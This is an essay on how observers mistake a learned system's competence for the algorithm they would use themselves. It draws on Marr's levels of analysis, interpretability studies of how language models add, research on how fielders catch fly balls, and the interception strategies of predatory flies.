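# Mistaking a learned system's competence for the algorithm an observer would use

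## What is the difference between what a system can do and how it does it?

A system's competence is what it gets right over a stated range of inputs, whatever its method. Its algorithm is the sequence of steps and intermediate quantities that takes it from input to output. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild can be equally competent at adding small numbers while using quite different algorithms. Observers mostly see the competence, and they tend to assume the system uses the method they would use themselves or the general one a textbook gives, which is the idealised algorithm for the task. Biologists, economists and psychologists have argued for decades about when that assumption is safe. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face the same question about systems whose methods nobody wrote down.

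### Two "as if" descriptions

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a man who throws a ball high in the air and catches it again behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations to predict its path. Dawkins did not assume that the man knows any calculus, and compared the case to using a slide rule without realising that it works by logarithms. But he also claimed that, below consciousness, "something functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations is going on" in the man's head.

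The strength of that claim depends on what "functionally equivalent" means. If it means only that the catcher ends up in the right place, it adds nothing to the "as if". If it means that something in the brain represents the ball's speed, direction and landing spot, it is a claim about the algorithm, and it could be false. A fielder who runs so that the ball's visual angle keeps changing in a set way never has to work out where the ball will land.

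The economist Milton Friedman made a more guarded claim in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that one could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the balls' travel, judges the angles by eye and calculates at lightning speed. Friedman did not believe that billiard players do this, and he made no claim about the mechanism they do use. He was confident in the predictions because anyone who could not somehow reach much the same results would not be an expert. He applied the same argument to economics, where theorists describe firms as if they calculated the most profitable output. Economists still dispute how to read and judge the essay, which a later book, also titled *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, describes as the most cited and most controversial piece of methodological writing in twentieth-century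 economics.

He did insist that an "as if" hypothesis come with the circumstances under which it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum gives nearly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but wildly wrong times for a feather and noticeably wrong ones for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. Similarly, if the billiard balls were heavier, a player who really worked from the formulas could put in the new weight and carry on, while one who had learned the shots by feel would need practice. So the "as if" description can predict well inside the range where people have checked it, but outside that range what happens depends on the actual method.

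### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr provided the standard vocabulary for distinguishing what a system can do from how it does it. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that we have to understand any information-processing device at three levels, which he explained using the example of a cash register.

The computational level covers what the register computes, which is addition, and why. Marr derives addition from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, however anyone writes the numbers or carries out the sum.

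The algorithmic level covers how the numbers are represented and what procedure turns the inputs into the output. Cash registers usually work with ordinary decimal digits, start from the right and carry when a column exceeds nine. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register, but with a brain instead of wires and transistors. Marr also describes a machine that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which played noughts and crosses using the standard unbeatable algorithm.

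The levels constrain each other only loosely, which is why one function has many algorithms. Algorithms can differ in how they represent the data. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary, or as XXXVII, and each form makes some facts easy to read off and others hard. Multiplying in Roman numerals, for example, is difficult. Marr notes that even with a fixed representation, several procedures can usually carry out the same task, some faster and some more tolerant of small errors in the data. A mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs and doesn't specify the steps between them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret AI performance, calls the resulting problem underdetermination: very different systems can produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone what produced it.

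The scheme carries over to language models fairly well. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates it with grammar. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "It finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb" is an algorithmic claim. Saying which neurons encode the subject's number is a claim about implementation. As *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the boundary between algorithm and implementation is less firm than in a cash register, because a trained network has no separate program that one could extract and run on something else.

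### Three ways to add two numbers

To add 36 and 59 by column addition, you start at the right. The sum 6 + 9 is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, which gives 95. Along the way, the method produces a last digit, a carry and a tens digit. It needs only the hundred sums of one-digit numbers and a rule for carrying, and these also suffice for longer numbers, which just have more columns.

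A second system could store the answers in a table and look up each one. Covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 takes 10,000 entries, and the entry for (36, 59) is 95. Going up to 999 takes a million entries, and each further digit multiplies the size of the table by a hundred. The system gives no answer at all for a pair outside the table. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in a gigantic list. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses this "Blockhead" to illustrate how sceptics see language models.

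The remaining method is odder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, answers this sum. They found two parallel paths. One worked out the last digit exactly (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5), while the other estimated the total at roughly 92. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

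This works for a reason that is easy to state. Numbers with the same last digit lie ten apart, so if the rough estimate is off by less than 5, exactly one candidate is closest to it, and that candidate is the true sum. At an error of exactly 5 two candidates tie. No carry ever appears. The trouble comes with size. Suppose that the estimate is good to about one per cent. For sums below 200 that is plenty. For 4,836 + 2,759, which makes 7,595, it leaves a band some 150 wide with about fifteen numbers in it that end in 5, and the method would tend to return an answer with the right last digit and something wrong further left. (That follows from the method as described. Haiku may well do something else with longer numbers.)

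If the estimate is good enough, all three methods give the right answer for all 10,000 pairs, so an examiner who tested only those pairs could not tell the methods apart.

A heuristic is an algorithm too, since its steps can be written down and programmed. It differs from the idealised algorithm in skipping some of the quantities that algorithm computes and in working only under certain conditions. Combining an estimate with a last digit, for example, skips the carry that column addition computes, and works only if the estimate is close enough. Column addition itself relies on a small memorised table. So it is useful to compare two methods by what information they take in, what they compute on the way and over what range they give right answers.

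Many cognitive scientists use "competence" to mean an inner capacity, as opposed to outward performance on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) deny that a system with a giant table of sums would be competent at addition in this sense, because it could not handle new cases. If competence instead means getting answers right over a stated range, the table is fully competent from 0 to 99 and not at all beyond. Both uses are consistent with the same facts, but the second is plainer and lets an observer establish competence without first working out the algorithm.

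### Three ways to be wrong about the method

An observer can mistake a system's heuristic for the idealised algorithm. Anyone who infers column addition from Haiku's correct two-digit sums makes this mistake, and will expect the same accuracy on longer numbers without good reason. The error overlaps with anthropomorphism, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as reading human-like tendencies into a model's output too easily. The two are distinct because people also use heuristics, and an observer can overrate a human fielder's calculations as easily as a machine's.

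The opposite mistake is to dismiss a general mechanism as a heuristic, or as mere memory, because it looks unfamiliar. Millière and Rathkopf call one form of it "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that any real difference from the human strategy shows that a model's solution lacks generality. Their example is a network that has learned a general procedure for addition that differs from ours. A possible real case comes from *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 study by the interpretability company Goodfire of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 back into February. It represents each number as positions on several circles, which amount to the remainders after dividing by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and it uses the same machinery for ordinary sums and for days of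 the week. If Goodfire is right, it would be a mistake to conclude that Llama had memorised the calendar because it doesn't carry digits as we do. Altering the output of this machinery changed the month that Llama named, which is decent evidence for Goodfire's account. However, the researchers had to push the circles to many times their natural size to get the effect, and they call their account incomplete.

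Finally, an observer can be right that the method is general and still name the wrong one. A person who assumed that Llama counts through the months one by one would make this mistake, and Marr made it for a while. In 1976, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it. Their second algorithm, from 1979, computed the same thing differently and fitted the evidence better. Marr concluded that algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or given too little information, which is why the experiments could distinguish two methods with the same goal.

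These mistakes have different consequences. Overrating a heuristic leads people to rely on a system where it will fail. Dismissing a general mechanism leads them to distrust or ignore an ability the system has. Naming the wrong general method may not affect predictions for a long time, but may later mislead anyone trying to repair the system or explain a failure.

### Looking inside a neural network

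Nearly all the evidence about the method a fielder or billiard player uses comes from watching their behaviour. Researchers can get more evidence about an artificial neural network's method, because they can read and change every number inside the network.

A neural network is in effect a long arithmetic formula with adjustable constants, called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total to get one outgoing number, its activity. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds later ones. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on many examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Two models that behave identically may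 use quite different computations, one relying on features that hold up in new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model produces each token in one forward pass, which runs the input through some layers that move information between positions in the text and others that process it at each position. If a model immediately answers 36 + 59 with a single token, any carry, last digit or rough estimate it computes exists only as activity inside that pass. Researchers use mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, to investigate which of these the model computes.

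Researchers in that field often describe their findings as circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that, according to its discoverers, carries out a particular task. The tools for finding and checking circuits differ in what they can establish.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's activity, such as whether a sum will need a carry. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore classify plain probes as descriptive and say they should be followed up with an intervention.

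Ablation is one such intervention, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution and sees what stops working. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero, so the damage can have little to do with the component's real role. Some researchers substitute the component's average output instead. Others use its activity on a different input of the same kind, which is a more natural replacement but requires suitable pairs of inputs.

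Activation patching takes three forward passes. The researcher runs the network on one input, say 36 + 59, and records the activity, then runs it on a second, say 36 + 52. In the third pass, the researcher runs the second input again but replaces one component's activity with the activity recorded in the first pass. If the answer changes from 88 to a number ending in 5, that component helps determine the last digit, at least for this pair of sums.

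Lindsey and colleagues tested how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. The model might have memorised the association, or it might first identify the state as Texas. When they suppressed the internal activity that represented Texas and switched on the activity that represented California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that it uses the intermediate step. They also found a shortcut operating alongside that step. Beckmann and Queloz think such mixtures of simple and sophisticated mechanisms are typical, and that the sensible question is which mechanism produces the model's answer on a given task.

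## How does a fielder reach a fly ball?

An outfielder in baseball, or a deep fielder in cricket, often starts many metres from where a high ball will come down and has about three seconds to get there. Psychologists call the question of how people manage this the outfielder problem. It is a harder version of Dawkins's throw and catch, because the catcher has to run, and it has become a standard case in arguments over whether people solve such tasks by calculation or by rule of thumb. In one group of theories, the fielder works out where the ball will land, while in the other the fielder runs so that the ball's visual angle follows a set pattern. The rules in this second group are commonly called the gaze heuristic.

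### Predicting the landing point

Trajectory prediction is the method closest to the one in a physics textbook. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, trace it to Saxberg, who suggested that outfielders perceive the ball's initial direction, speed and angle and use them to simulate its flight internally. The simulation predicts where the ball will land, so the fielder can run there and wait.

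It is easy to calculate where a fly ball will come down if you ignore air resistance. Suppose the ball leaves the bat at 15 metres per second horizontally and 15 metres per second upwards, and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared. The ball climbs for 1.5 seconds and takes another 1.5 to fall back to its starting height. It travels 45 metres horizontally in those three seconds, so the fielder should stand 45 metres from the batter.

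Air resistance makes it harder to predict where a fly ball will land. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, cite an estimate that it takes up to 40% off the distance a well-hit baseball would otherwise travel, and the loss varies with the kind of ball. In their example, three balls are launched at 45 degrees towards a fielder 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second. They land 5 metres in front of the fielder, at the fielder's feet and 5 metres behind, respectively. After 0.84 seconds the three paths still almost overlap, so the fielder has little to distinguish them by. Yet by that time the fielders in their experiment had already set off in the right direction on 74% of catches. This is puzzling if fielders need to know the landing point before they start, but less so if they only need to know which way to go.

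### Chapman's rule

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that a fielder could tell which direction to run from the ball's elevation angle, a, which is the angle between the horizontal and the line from the fielder's eye to the ball. The tangent of a is the ball's height above the eye divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

Let v be the ball's horizontal speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and T the total flight time. At time t the ball's height is ½gt(T − t), which is zero at launch and zero again at landing. For someone standing at the landing point, the horizontal distance to the ball is v(T − t), because the ball still has T − t seconds to travel. When you divide the height by the distance, T − t cancels:

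tan a = gt / 2v

Only t varies on the right side, so the tangent rises at a constant rate for the whole flight. For the ball described above, it rises by 1/3 every second.

A fielder standing anywhere else sees something different. Here is the tangent for the same ball seen from the landing point, from 5 metres beyond it (50 metres from the bat) and from 5 metres short of it (40 metres from the bat).

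| Time (s) | At the landing point | 5 m beyond it | 5 m short of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

From 5 metres beyond the landing point, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises by 0.29 in the first second and 0.21 in the next, then stalls and drops to zero as the ball falls in front of the fielder. From 5 metres short of it, the tangent rises faster and faster until the ball passes overhead. So a fielder should come in if the tangent's rise is slowing and go back if it is speeding up. Half a second into the flight, though, the elevation angles at neighbouring positions differ by little more than a degree.

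Chapman's result also applies to a moving fielder. Suppose the one at 50 metres runs forward at a steady 1.67 metres per second, just fast enough to arrive with the ball. Fielder and ball now approach each other at 16.67 metres per second instead of 15, and the tangent becomes 0.3t, which again rises at a constant rate. A fielder who doesn't know where the ball will land can therefore reach it by adjusting their running speed until the tangent rises steadily. Researchers call this rule optical acceleration cancellation.

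Chapman assumed that the ball follows a parabola and the fielder runs at a steady speed, but neither is true in real play. McLeod and Dienes give a more general reason why the rule works. As the ball drops to catching height, its height above the fielder's eye shrinks to zero. If the tangent, which is the ratio of this height to the ball's horizontal distance, is still positive and finite at that moment, the distance must also have shrunk to zero, so the fielder is in the right place. Any steady rise in the tangent meets this condition, provided the fielder can run fast enough to maintain it. The argument does not assume a parabola, so it still holds when there is air resistance.

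The rate at which the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises affects the path the catcher runs. Höfer and colleagues (2018), in *No free lunch in ball catching*, simulated a catcher who kept the tangent rising at 0.1885 per second, when the rate for a steady run was 0.2085. The catcher ran away from the ball for the first 0.8 seconds, then turned round and still caught it. A catcher who cancels the tangent's acceleration doesn't need to pick a rate in advance, because this strategy maintains whatever rate the tangent had a moment ago.

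### Constant angles and straight lines

Writers often give a simpler rule instead. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) quote the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's version, in which fielders watch the ball as they run and keep adjusting their speed so that "the angle of gaze remains constant".

Keeping the angle constant for a whole flight goes badly wrong. For the fielder at 50 metres, the tangent is about 0.15 after half a second. To keep it there until the ball reached its peak one second later, the fielder would have to run 49 metres backwards in that second, to 99 metres from the bat, even though the ball will land 5 metres in front of where they started. McLeod and Dienes likewise object that a constant angle can send fielders the wrong way for balls that land in front of them, and past the right spot for balls that land behind.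 In the catches they plotted, the angle rose throughout the run, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Letting the angle itself rise at a constant rate doesn't work well either, because the angle may then pass 90 degrees, meaning the ball has gone overhead. The tangent grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees, so if the tangent rises steadily, the angle rises more slowly as it nears 90 degrees.

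All of this concerns balls hit straight at the fielder. For balls hit to one side, Chapman added the rule that the fielder runs so as to keep the horizontal bearing to the ball constant. In *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995) proposed a single rule to replace both. Under this rule, the fielder runs so that the ball's image rises in a straight line, called a linear optical trajectory. This keeps constant the ratio of the tangent of the ball's elevation angle to the tangent of the horizontal angle between the ball and home plate.

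They proposed the rule because people seem to be poor at telling one acceleration from another, and a straight line lets the fielder judge shape instead of timing. The Spokesman-Review reported in 1995 that the team had videotaped college students chasing fly balls and found that they ran along slightly curved paths, as the rule predicts. The rule doesn't help with a ball hit straight at the fielder, because that ball's image moves along a vertical line whether the fielder runs well or badly.

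### Six skilled catchers

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a man who had played professional cricket. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each catcher, at an angle of 45 degrees and at unpredictable speeds, so a ball might drop short or go over the catcher's head. Every ball came straight down the line, so the catcher only had to choose whether to go forwards, go backwards or stay put. The researchers measured the catcher's position from the film every 0.12 seconds and calculated the ball's path, allowing for drag, from its launch, flight time and landing place.

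On long runs the catchers kept accelerating, on medium ones they settled to a steady speed, and on short ones they sped up and then slowed down. On all three kinds of run, after waiting about half a second, they ran so that the acceleration of the tangent stayed close to zero. It differed reliably from zero in only one of a sample of 15 catches by one man, and in only two of 27 catches by the others.

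Failing to detect a difference from zero is weak evidence by itself, since noisy measurements would give the same result. McLeod and Dienes therefore calculated what a catcher would have seen on a run that missed the ball by 2 metres, about the smallest distance he could not make up by lunging. In every flight they plotted, the actual values were close enough to zero to bring him within 2 metres of the ball.

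They then raised the launch angle to 64 degrees, so the ball took about four seconds instead of three to cover a similar distance. A fielder who knew where it was going could have used the extra second to get there and wait. Instead, the fielder ran more slowly and arrived at the same time as the ball. His speeds on three of these runs did not overlap with his speeds on three runs for the lower ball. Fielders were always still moving when they made a catch, unless they'd had only a metre or two to cover. One of the misses also fits the rule. The fielder set off too slowly for a ball going over his head, the tangent kept accelerating, and he kept speeding up until the ball passed just out of reach.

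Arriving just as the ball does is strong evidence that a fielder isn't running to a predicted spot, since someone who knows where to stand has no reason to risk arriving at the last moment. It is much weaker evidence against prediction in general. A fielder could predict both where and when the ball will land, and set their running speed by dividing the distance left by the time left. They would also arrive with the ball, and would run more slowly for a higher one. If the ball follows a parabola, Chapman's result implies that the tangent of its elevation angle would rise steadily too.

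McLeod and Dienes concluded that the method fielders use gets them to the right place without revealing where it is. But they had not tested what fielders know, and they left open the possibility that fielders know the landing point and choose not to use it. They also did not claim to know how the brain keeps the acceleration near zero.

### Impossible flights

To test the theories against each other, researchers need fly balls for which the theories predict different runs. In a 2009 study, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren used virtual reality, which let them send balls along paths that no real ball could follow. According to Brown University (2010), where they did the work, eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore headsets and chased the virtual balls around a space 40 feet square.

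Trajectory prediction, the linear optical trajectory and optical acceleration cancellation all lead a fielder along much the same route to catch a ball on an ordinary flight. On the impossible flights, the players kept tracking the ball and ran forwards or backwards to cancel its optical acceleration. Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fielders make one early prediction and stick to it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising the prediction, because they would then also respond when the ball moved unexpectedly.

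*Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) describes real balls that also follow strange paths: towering hits with cusps and loops near the top, which even professionals sometimes find hard to approach gracefully. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite that paper as confirming that fielders cancel optical acceleration even on flights like these. This is a notable concession from McBeath, who had proposed the straight-line rule as a rival.

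### Giving up and looking away

Fielders also judge some balls to be out of reach. Optical acceleration is a poor guide to this because it shows whether the catcher needs to speed up, but not by how much. The angle of elevation doesn't reveal how far away the ball is, since it is 45 degrees both for a ball 1 metre up and 1 metre away and for one 10 metres up and 10 metres away. A catcher with no other information could recognise that a ball was out of reach only by running at full speed and finding that the tangent of the angle was still not rising at a steady rate.

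Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, checked whether people need to do that. Their six participants had each played ball sports for at least 11 years, though none had played baseball. A machine 20 metres away fired 96 tennis balls at each of them, and they had to catch as many as they could and call "no" as soon as they realised a ball was uncatchable. The researchers analysed 218 of these calls. On average, the participants were running at 46% of their top speed when they called, and some were standing still. They had exceeded 90% of their top speed before only two of the calls. They took 1.42 seconds on average to decide, and never called "no" for a ball they then caught.

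So this judgement must draw on something besides optical acceleration. People seem to have at least a rough idea of how far away the ball will land and how long it will take, or to use some visual cue that stands in for these. But they could use one kind of information to decide whether to chase a ball and another to guide their running. Postma and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that researchers need a new account of how people control the run.

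Researchers also disagree about whether fielders have to keep watching the ball. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a ball hit deep into center field, ran toward the fence and caught it over his shoulder. Some researchers think fielders normally work this way: they look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014), in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, noted that almost nobody had tested whether catchers need to watch the ball all the way. Their experiment supported the gaze heuristic, since people kept their eyes on the ball as they ran, even when it was going over their heads. Mays's catch is famous partly because fielders rarely do what he did. But the gaze heuristic requires a continuous view of the ball, so it cannot explain the part of his run when he couldn't see it.

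### Changing gravity

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that prediction guides the run. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration doesn't need a value for gravity, but one who predicts the ball's flight has to assume one, and so should make particular mistakes in a virtual world where gravity differs slightly from normal.

In this model, the fielder knows the ball's real size and gets its distance from how small it looks. Multiplying the distance by the rate at which the elevation angle begins to rise gives the ball's upward speed. Twice that speed, divided by gravity, is the time until the ball returns to eye level. For example, if a ball 45 metres away starts to rise at a third of a radian per second, it is climbing at 15 metres per second and will return to eye level in about three seconds. Similar reasoning gives the landing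 point. The modelled fielder keeps updating these estimates while moving, and aims for a speed equal to the distance left divided by the time left.

Aguado and López-Moliner tested 12 people and discarded one person's data because the eye tracking was too noisy. Each participant did 900 trials in a headset, chasing a virtual football that started 40 metres away. Gravity and ball size were each normal, 10% above normal or 10% below. Flights lasted around 3.5 seconds. The ball always came down 3 metres from the participant's starting point, in one of ten directions, and disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. Participants went to where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it had reached eye level. They got no feedback.

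When gravity was stronger than normal, people's paths bulged more if the ball was landing in front of them and less if it was landing behind. A fielder who expects Earth's gravity would overestimate the time left and move in this way, and the predictive model reproduced the pattern. A version of optical acceleration cancellation that also handles sideways movement produced symmetrical effects for balls in front and behind, and it still didn't match people's paths when the researchers gave it more adjustable parameters. The two models were closer on running speed. The predictive model accounted for about 98% of the variation in both directions, compared with 94% sideways and 96% in depth for the heuristic.

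A blend that gave Earth's gravity a weight of 0.192 and the simulated gravity the rest fit the paths best. With that blend, a 10% change in gravity causes an error of only about 2% in the estimated flight time, so the case for prediction depends on small deviations that recur over thousands of trials. A weight of about 0.5 fit the button presses better. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people fall back on prior knowledge once they can no longer see the ball. That is plausible, but it means that one fixed weight will not fit both sets of data.

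The task also differed greatly from outfielding. Participants had to cover only 3 metres in 3.5 seconds, whereas McLeod and Dienes had a man run 8 to 10 metres in about three seconds. The virtual balls met none of the air resistance that makes prediction difficult outdoors. The analysis of the paths stopped when the ball vanished, so the hidden part of the flight cannot have produced the gravity effect directly. But people who know that the ball is about to vanish, and who never find out whether they would have caught it, have more reason than usual to guess where it will land.

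Even so, the study changes how one should read the earlier ones. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that, at normal gravity, their model and optical acceleration cancellation give "nearly indistinguishable" predictions. They apply this to the study by Fink, Foo and Warren too, though it is easier to accept for the ordinary flights in that study than for the impossible ones. If they are right, measuring ordinary catches more precisely would do little to show which method fielders use, because a fielder using either one would run in almost the same way.

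Other experiments support the idea that people have some built-in expectation about gravity. In *Embeddedness of Earth's gravity in visual perception*, Deeb and Domini (2024) had 11 people watch a small virtual ball fall off a tabletop and mark where it landed. The ball's path had the same shape under simulated Mercury, Earth and Jupiter gravity, and only its speed differed. But people marked landing points further from the table under Jupiter's gravity and nearer under Mercury's, as they would if they expected the ball to fall as it does on Earth. The difference disappeared for a new group who saw the scene upside down, with the ball falling upwards.

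Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, found similar errors when people tried to intercept simulated fly balls that disappeared from view. People who had already watched the altered flights in full also used that experience. In both studies, though, participants could not guide their movements by watching the ball. The results therefore show that people can take gravity into account when predicting a ball's path, but they don't show whether people do so when they can see the ball all the way.

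### Prediction that looks like a heuristic

Belousov and colleagues asked what an ideal catcher would do. Their simulated catcher has a blurred view of the ball that worsens as the ball moves away from the centre of its gaze, and an uncertain internal model of the ball's flight. At every step it plans all its remaining movements, with penalties for missing the ball, being unsure and using energy. It makes the first movement, then looks again and replans. Engineers call this kind of problem optimal control under uncertainty.

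The researchers gave the catcher a ball that flew 15 metres in three seconds and landed about 6 metres away, as in an earlier experiment with people. The catcher watched the ball throughout and ran in a slight curve. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, the bearing stayed within 5 degrees of constant, and the ball's image followed a straight line. An observer could have concluded that the catcher was using any of the rules in the literature. But nobody had programmed those rules into it, and it was predicting the ball's flight throughout. So an observer can mistake prediction for a simple rule, as well as the other way round.

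When the catcher could not reach the ball by running backwards, it turned away, sprinted and then looked back to find the ball, much as Mays did, and the regular angles disappeared. The catcher turned and ran to the landing point when its predictions were reliable and its reactions were slow compared with the length of the flight, and it looked at the ball more often when its predictions were poor. A single calculation therefore produces both behaviours. This helps with a difficulty that *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, raises about the heuristics, which is that people with several separate rules would need some way of deciding when to switch between them.

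But this simulation shows the best way for a fielder to act, and does not show that the brain carries out the optimisation. Belousov and colleagues describe it as an explanation at Marr's computational level. A fielder who had simply learned to cancel optical acceleration would do about as well on the easy balls.

Höfer and colleagues compared the two approaches by simulating catchers chasing baseballs launched at 20 to 40 metres per second. When the balls flew along perfect parabolas and the catchers had perfect information, well-designed catchers of both kinds ended up almost exactly at the landing point. With air resistance, the predictive catchers did much worse if they assumed the wrong amount of drag, while the catchers that steered by angle did not need a drag estimate.

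The predictive catchers performed better under heavy random noise in the ball's path, the catcher's senses and its movements. Even a little noise impaired the plain acceleration-cancelling catcher, because calculating an acceleration from noisy positions magnifies the errors. The researchers fixed much of this by having it compare the tangent's current rate of rise with the rate a sixth of a second earlier, averaging both over short periods. This version worked under moderate noise. Because it needs only velocities, it also weakens the objection that people cannot use Chapman's rule because they perceive accelerations badly.

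Höfer and colleagues then trained a simulated agent to catch from camera images, in a world with drag but no random noise, and it learned an angle-based rule. This shows that general-purpose learning can produce a gaze heuristic without anyone building it in. It does not show that learning is more likely to produce a gaze heuristic than the predictive method, because they restricted the agent to a simple form of controller that could not have implemented that method.

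### How well the gaze heuristic describes people

Optical acceleration cancellation has described fielders' movements well. If the ball is coming roughly towards a fielder who can reach it and can see it, the tangent of its elevation angle will rise at a nearly steady rate. The constant-angle version does not fit how people move, and neither does a model in which the fielder works out the landing point once, goes there and waits. Even the fielder in Aguado and López-Moliner's model keeps revising the estimate while running. This is very different from solving the equations and then acting on the answer, which is how one might naturally read Dawkins.

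The popular conclusion that fielders therefore predict nothing is much less certain. People can tell that a ball is out of reach well before they get to full speed, and they expect objects to fall as they do on Earth. Whether they use this knowledge to steer an ordinary run is unsettled, and the best evidence that they do comes from 11 people walking short distances. It seems quite likely that fielders steer mainly by the ball's angle while they can see it, and rely more on prediction when they have to look away or decide whether to give up. A proper test would change gravity for fielders running at full speed, with realistic air resistance and a ball they could see until it reached the glove.

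## What do hunting and homing animals compute?

Predators that catch moving prey, like fielders, can either work out a meeting point or steer by an angle. An animal that has wandered far from its nest has to find its way back, and here too an observer can write down a textbook calculation and ask whether the animal performs it. Many of the best-studied cases are insects. Their tiny brains make elaborate calculation seem unlikely, but researchers have underestimated as well as overestimated how much they compute.

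### Steering towards moving prey

Biologists say a predator is using pursuit when it heads for its prey's current position. It turns at a rate proportional to the angle between its heading and the line of sight to the prey. If the prey crosses in front, the predator curves round behind it and catches it only if the predator is faster. Houseflies and tiger beetles hunt or chase mates this way.

To intercept the prey instead, the predator has to aim ahead of it. Suppose the prey is 50 centimetres due north and flying east at 0.3 metres per second, and the predator flies at 0.5 metres per second. If the predator heads 37 degrees east of north, it moves 0.3 metres east and 0.4 metres north every second. The prey stays due north of it while the gap closes, and they meet after 1.25 seconds. Any two moving objects will collide if the line of sight between them keeps its compass direction while it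 gets shorter. Keeping that direction fixed is called the constant bearing strategy.

This strategy describes a good course without specifying how to find one. Calculating the 37 degrees would take the prey's speed and direction, which a small fly has no easy way to measure. Proportional navigation, a rule that engineers use in guided missiles, gets there without them:

turn rate = N × rotation rate of the line of sight

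Here N is a fixed number. If N is 3 and the line of sight is swinging clockwise at 20 degrees per second, the predator turns clockwise at 60 degrees per second. As its heading improves, the line swings more slowly, and when the line stops swinging, the predator stops turning and is on a collision course. If N is 1, the predator turns as fast as the line does, so it keeps whatever lead it started with. Like a fielder cancelling optical acceleration, a predator using this rule never computes where it will meet its prey.

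### Robber flies and killer flies

In *A Novel Interception Strategy in a Miniature Robber Fly*, Wardill, Fabian and colleagues (2017) pulled small beads on fishing line past wild robber flies about 6 millimetres long and filmed the attacks with two high-speed cameras. In 63 attacks on a bead moving at constant speed, the line of sight from fly to bead stayed within about 3 degrees of its typical direction for 80% of the flight. In four more attacks, the researchers slowed or reversed the bead after take-off, and the flies changed course to keep that direction constant. Four attacks is a very small sample, but a fly that had settled on a meeting point at take-off would have flown to the wrong place.

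Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) then tested whether a particular rule could reproduce whole flights. Their paper, *Interception by two predatory fly species*, added the killer fly, which is smaller than the robber fly, sees less sharply and attacks from much closer. To present unpredictable targets, they swung a bead from a stick in front of the robber flies (17 flights) and released live fruit flies near the killer flies (8 flights). They then simulated each attack with a fly that started at the real one's position and heading and copied its forward speed, while a rule determined when it turned.

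Pure pursuit explained almost none of the flies' turning, since the angle between a fly's heading and its target accounted for at most 4% of the variation in how fast it turned. With unpredictable targets, the rotation of the line of sight, which proportional navigation uses, accounted for 59% of that variation in robber flies and 57% in killer flies. Proportional navigation produced simulated headings within 7 to 10 degrees of the real ones on average, and paths that ran 4 to 8 millimetres from the real ones. That distance is small for a robber fly, which may attack from half a metre away, but more significant for a killer fly, whose whole attack may cover only a few centimetres.

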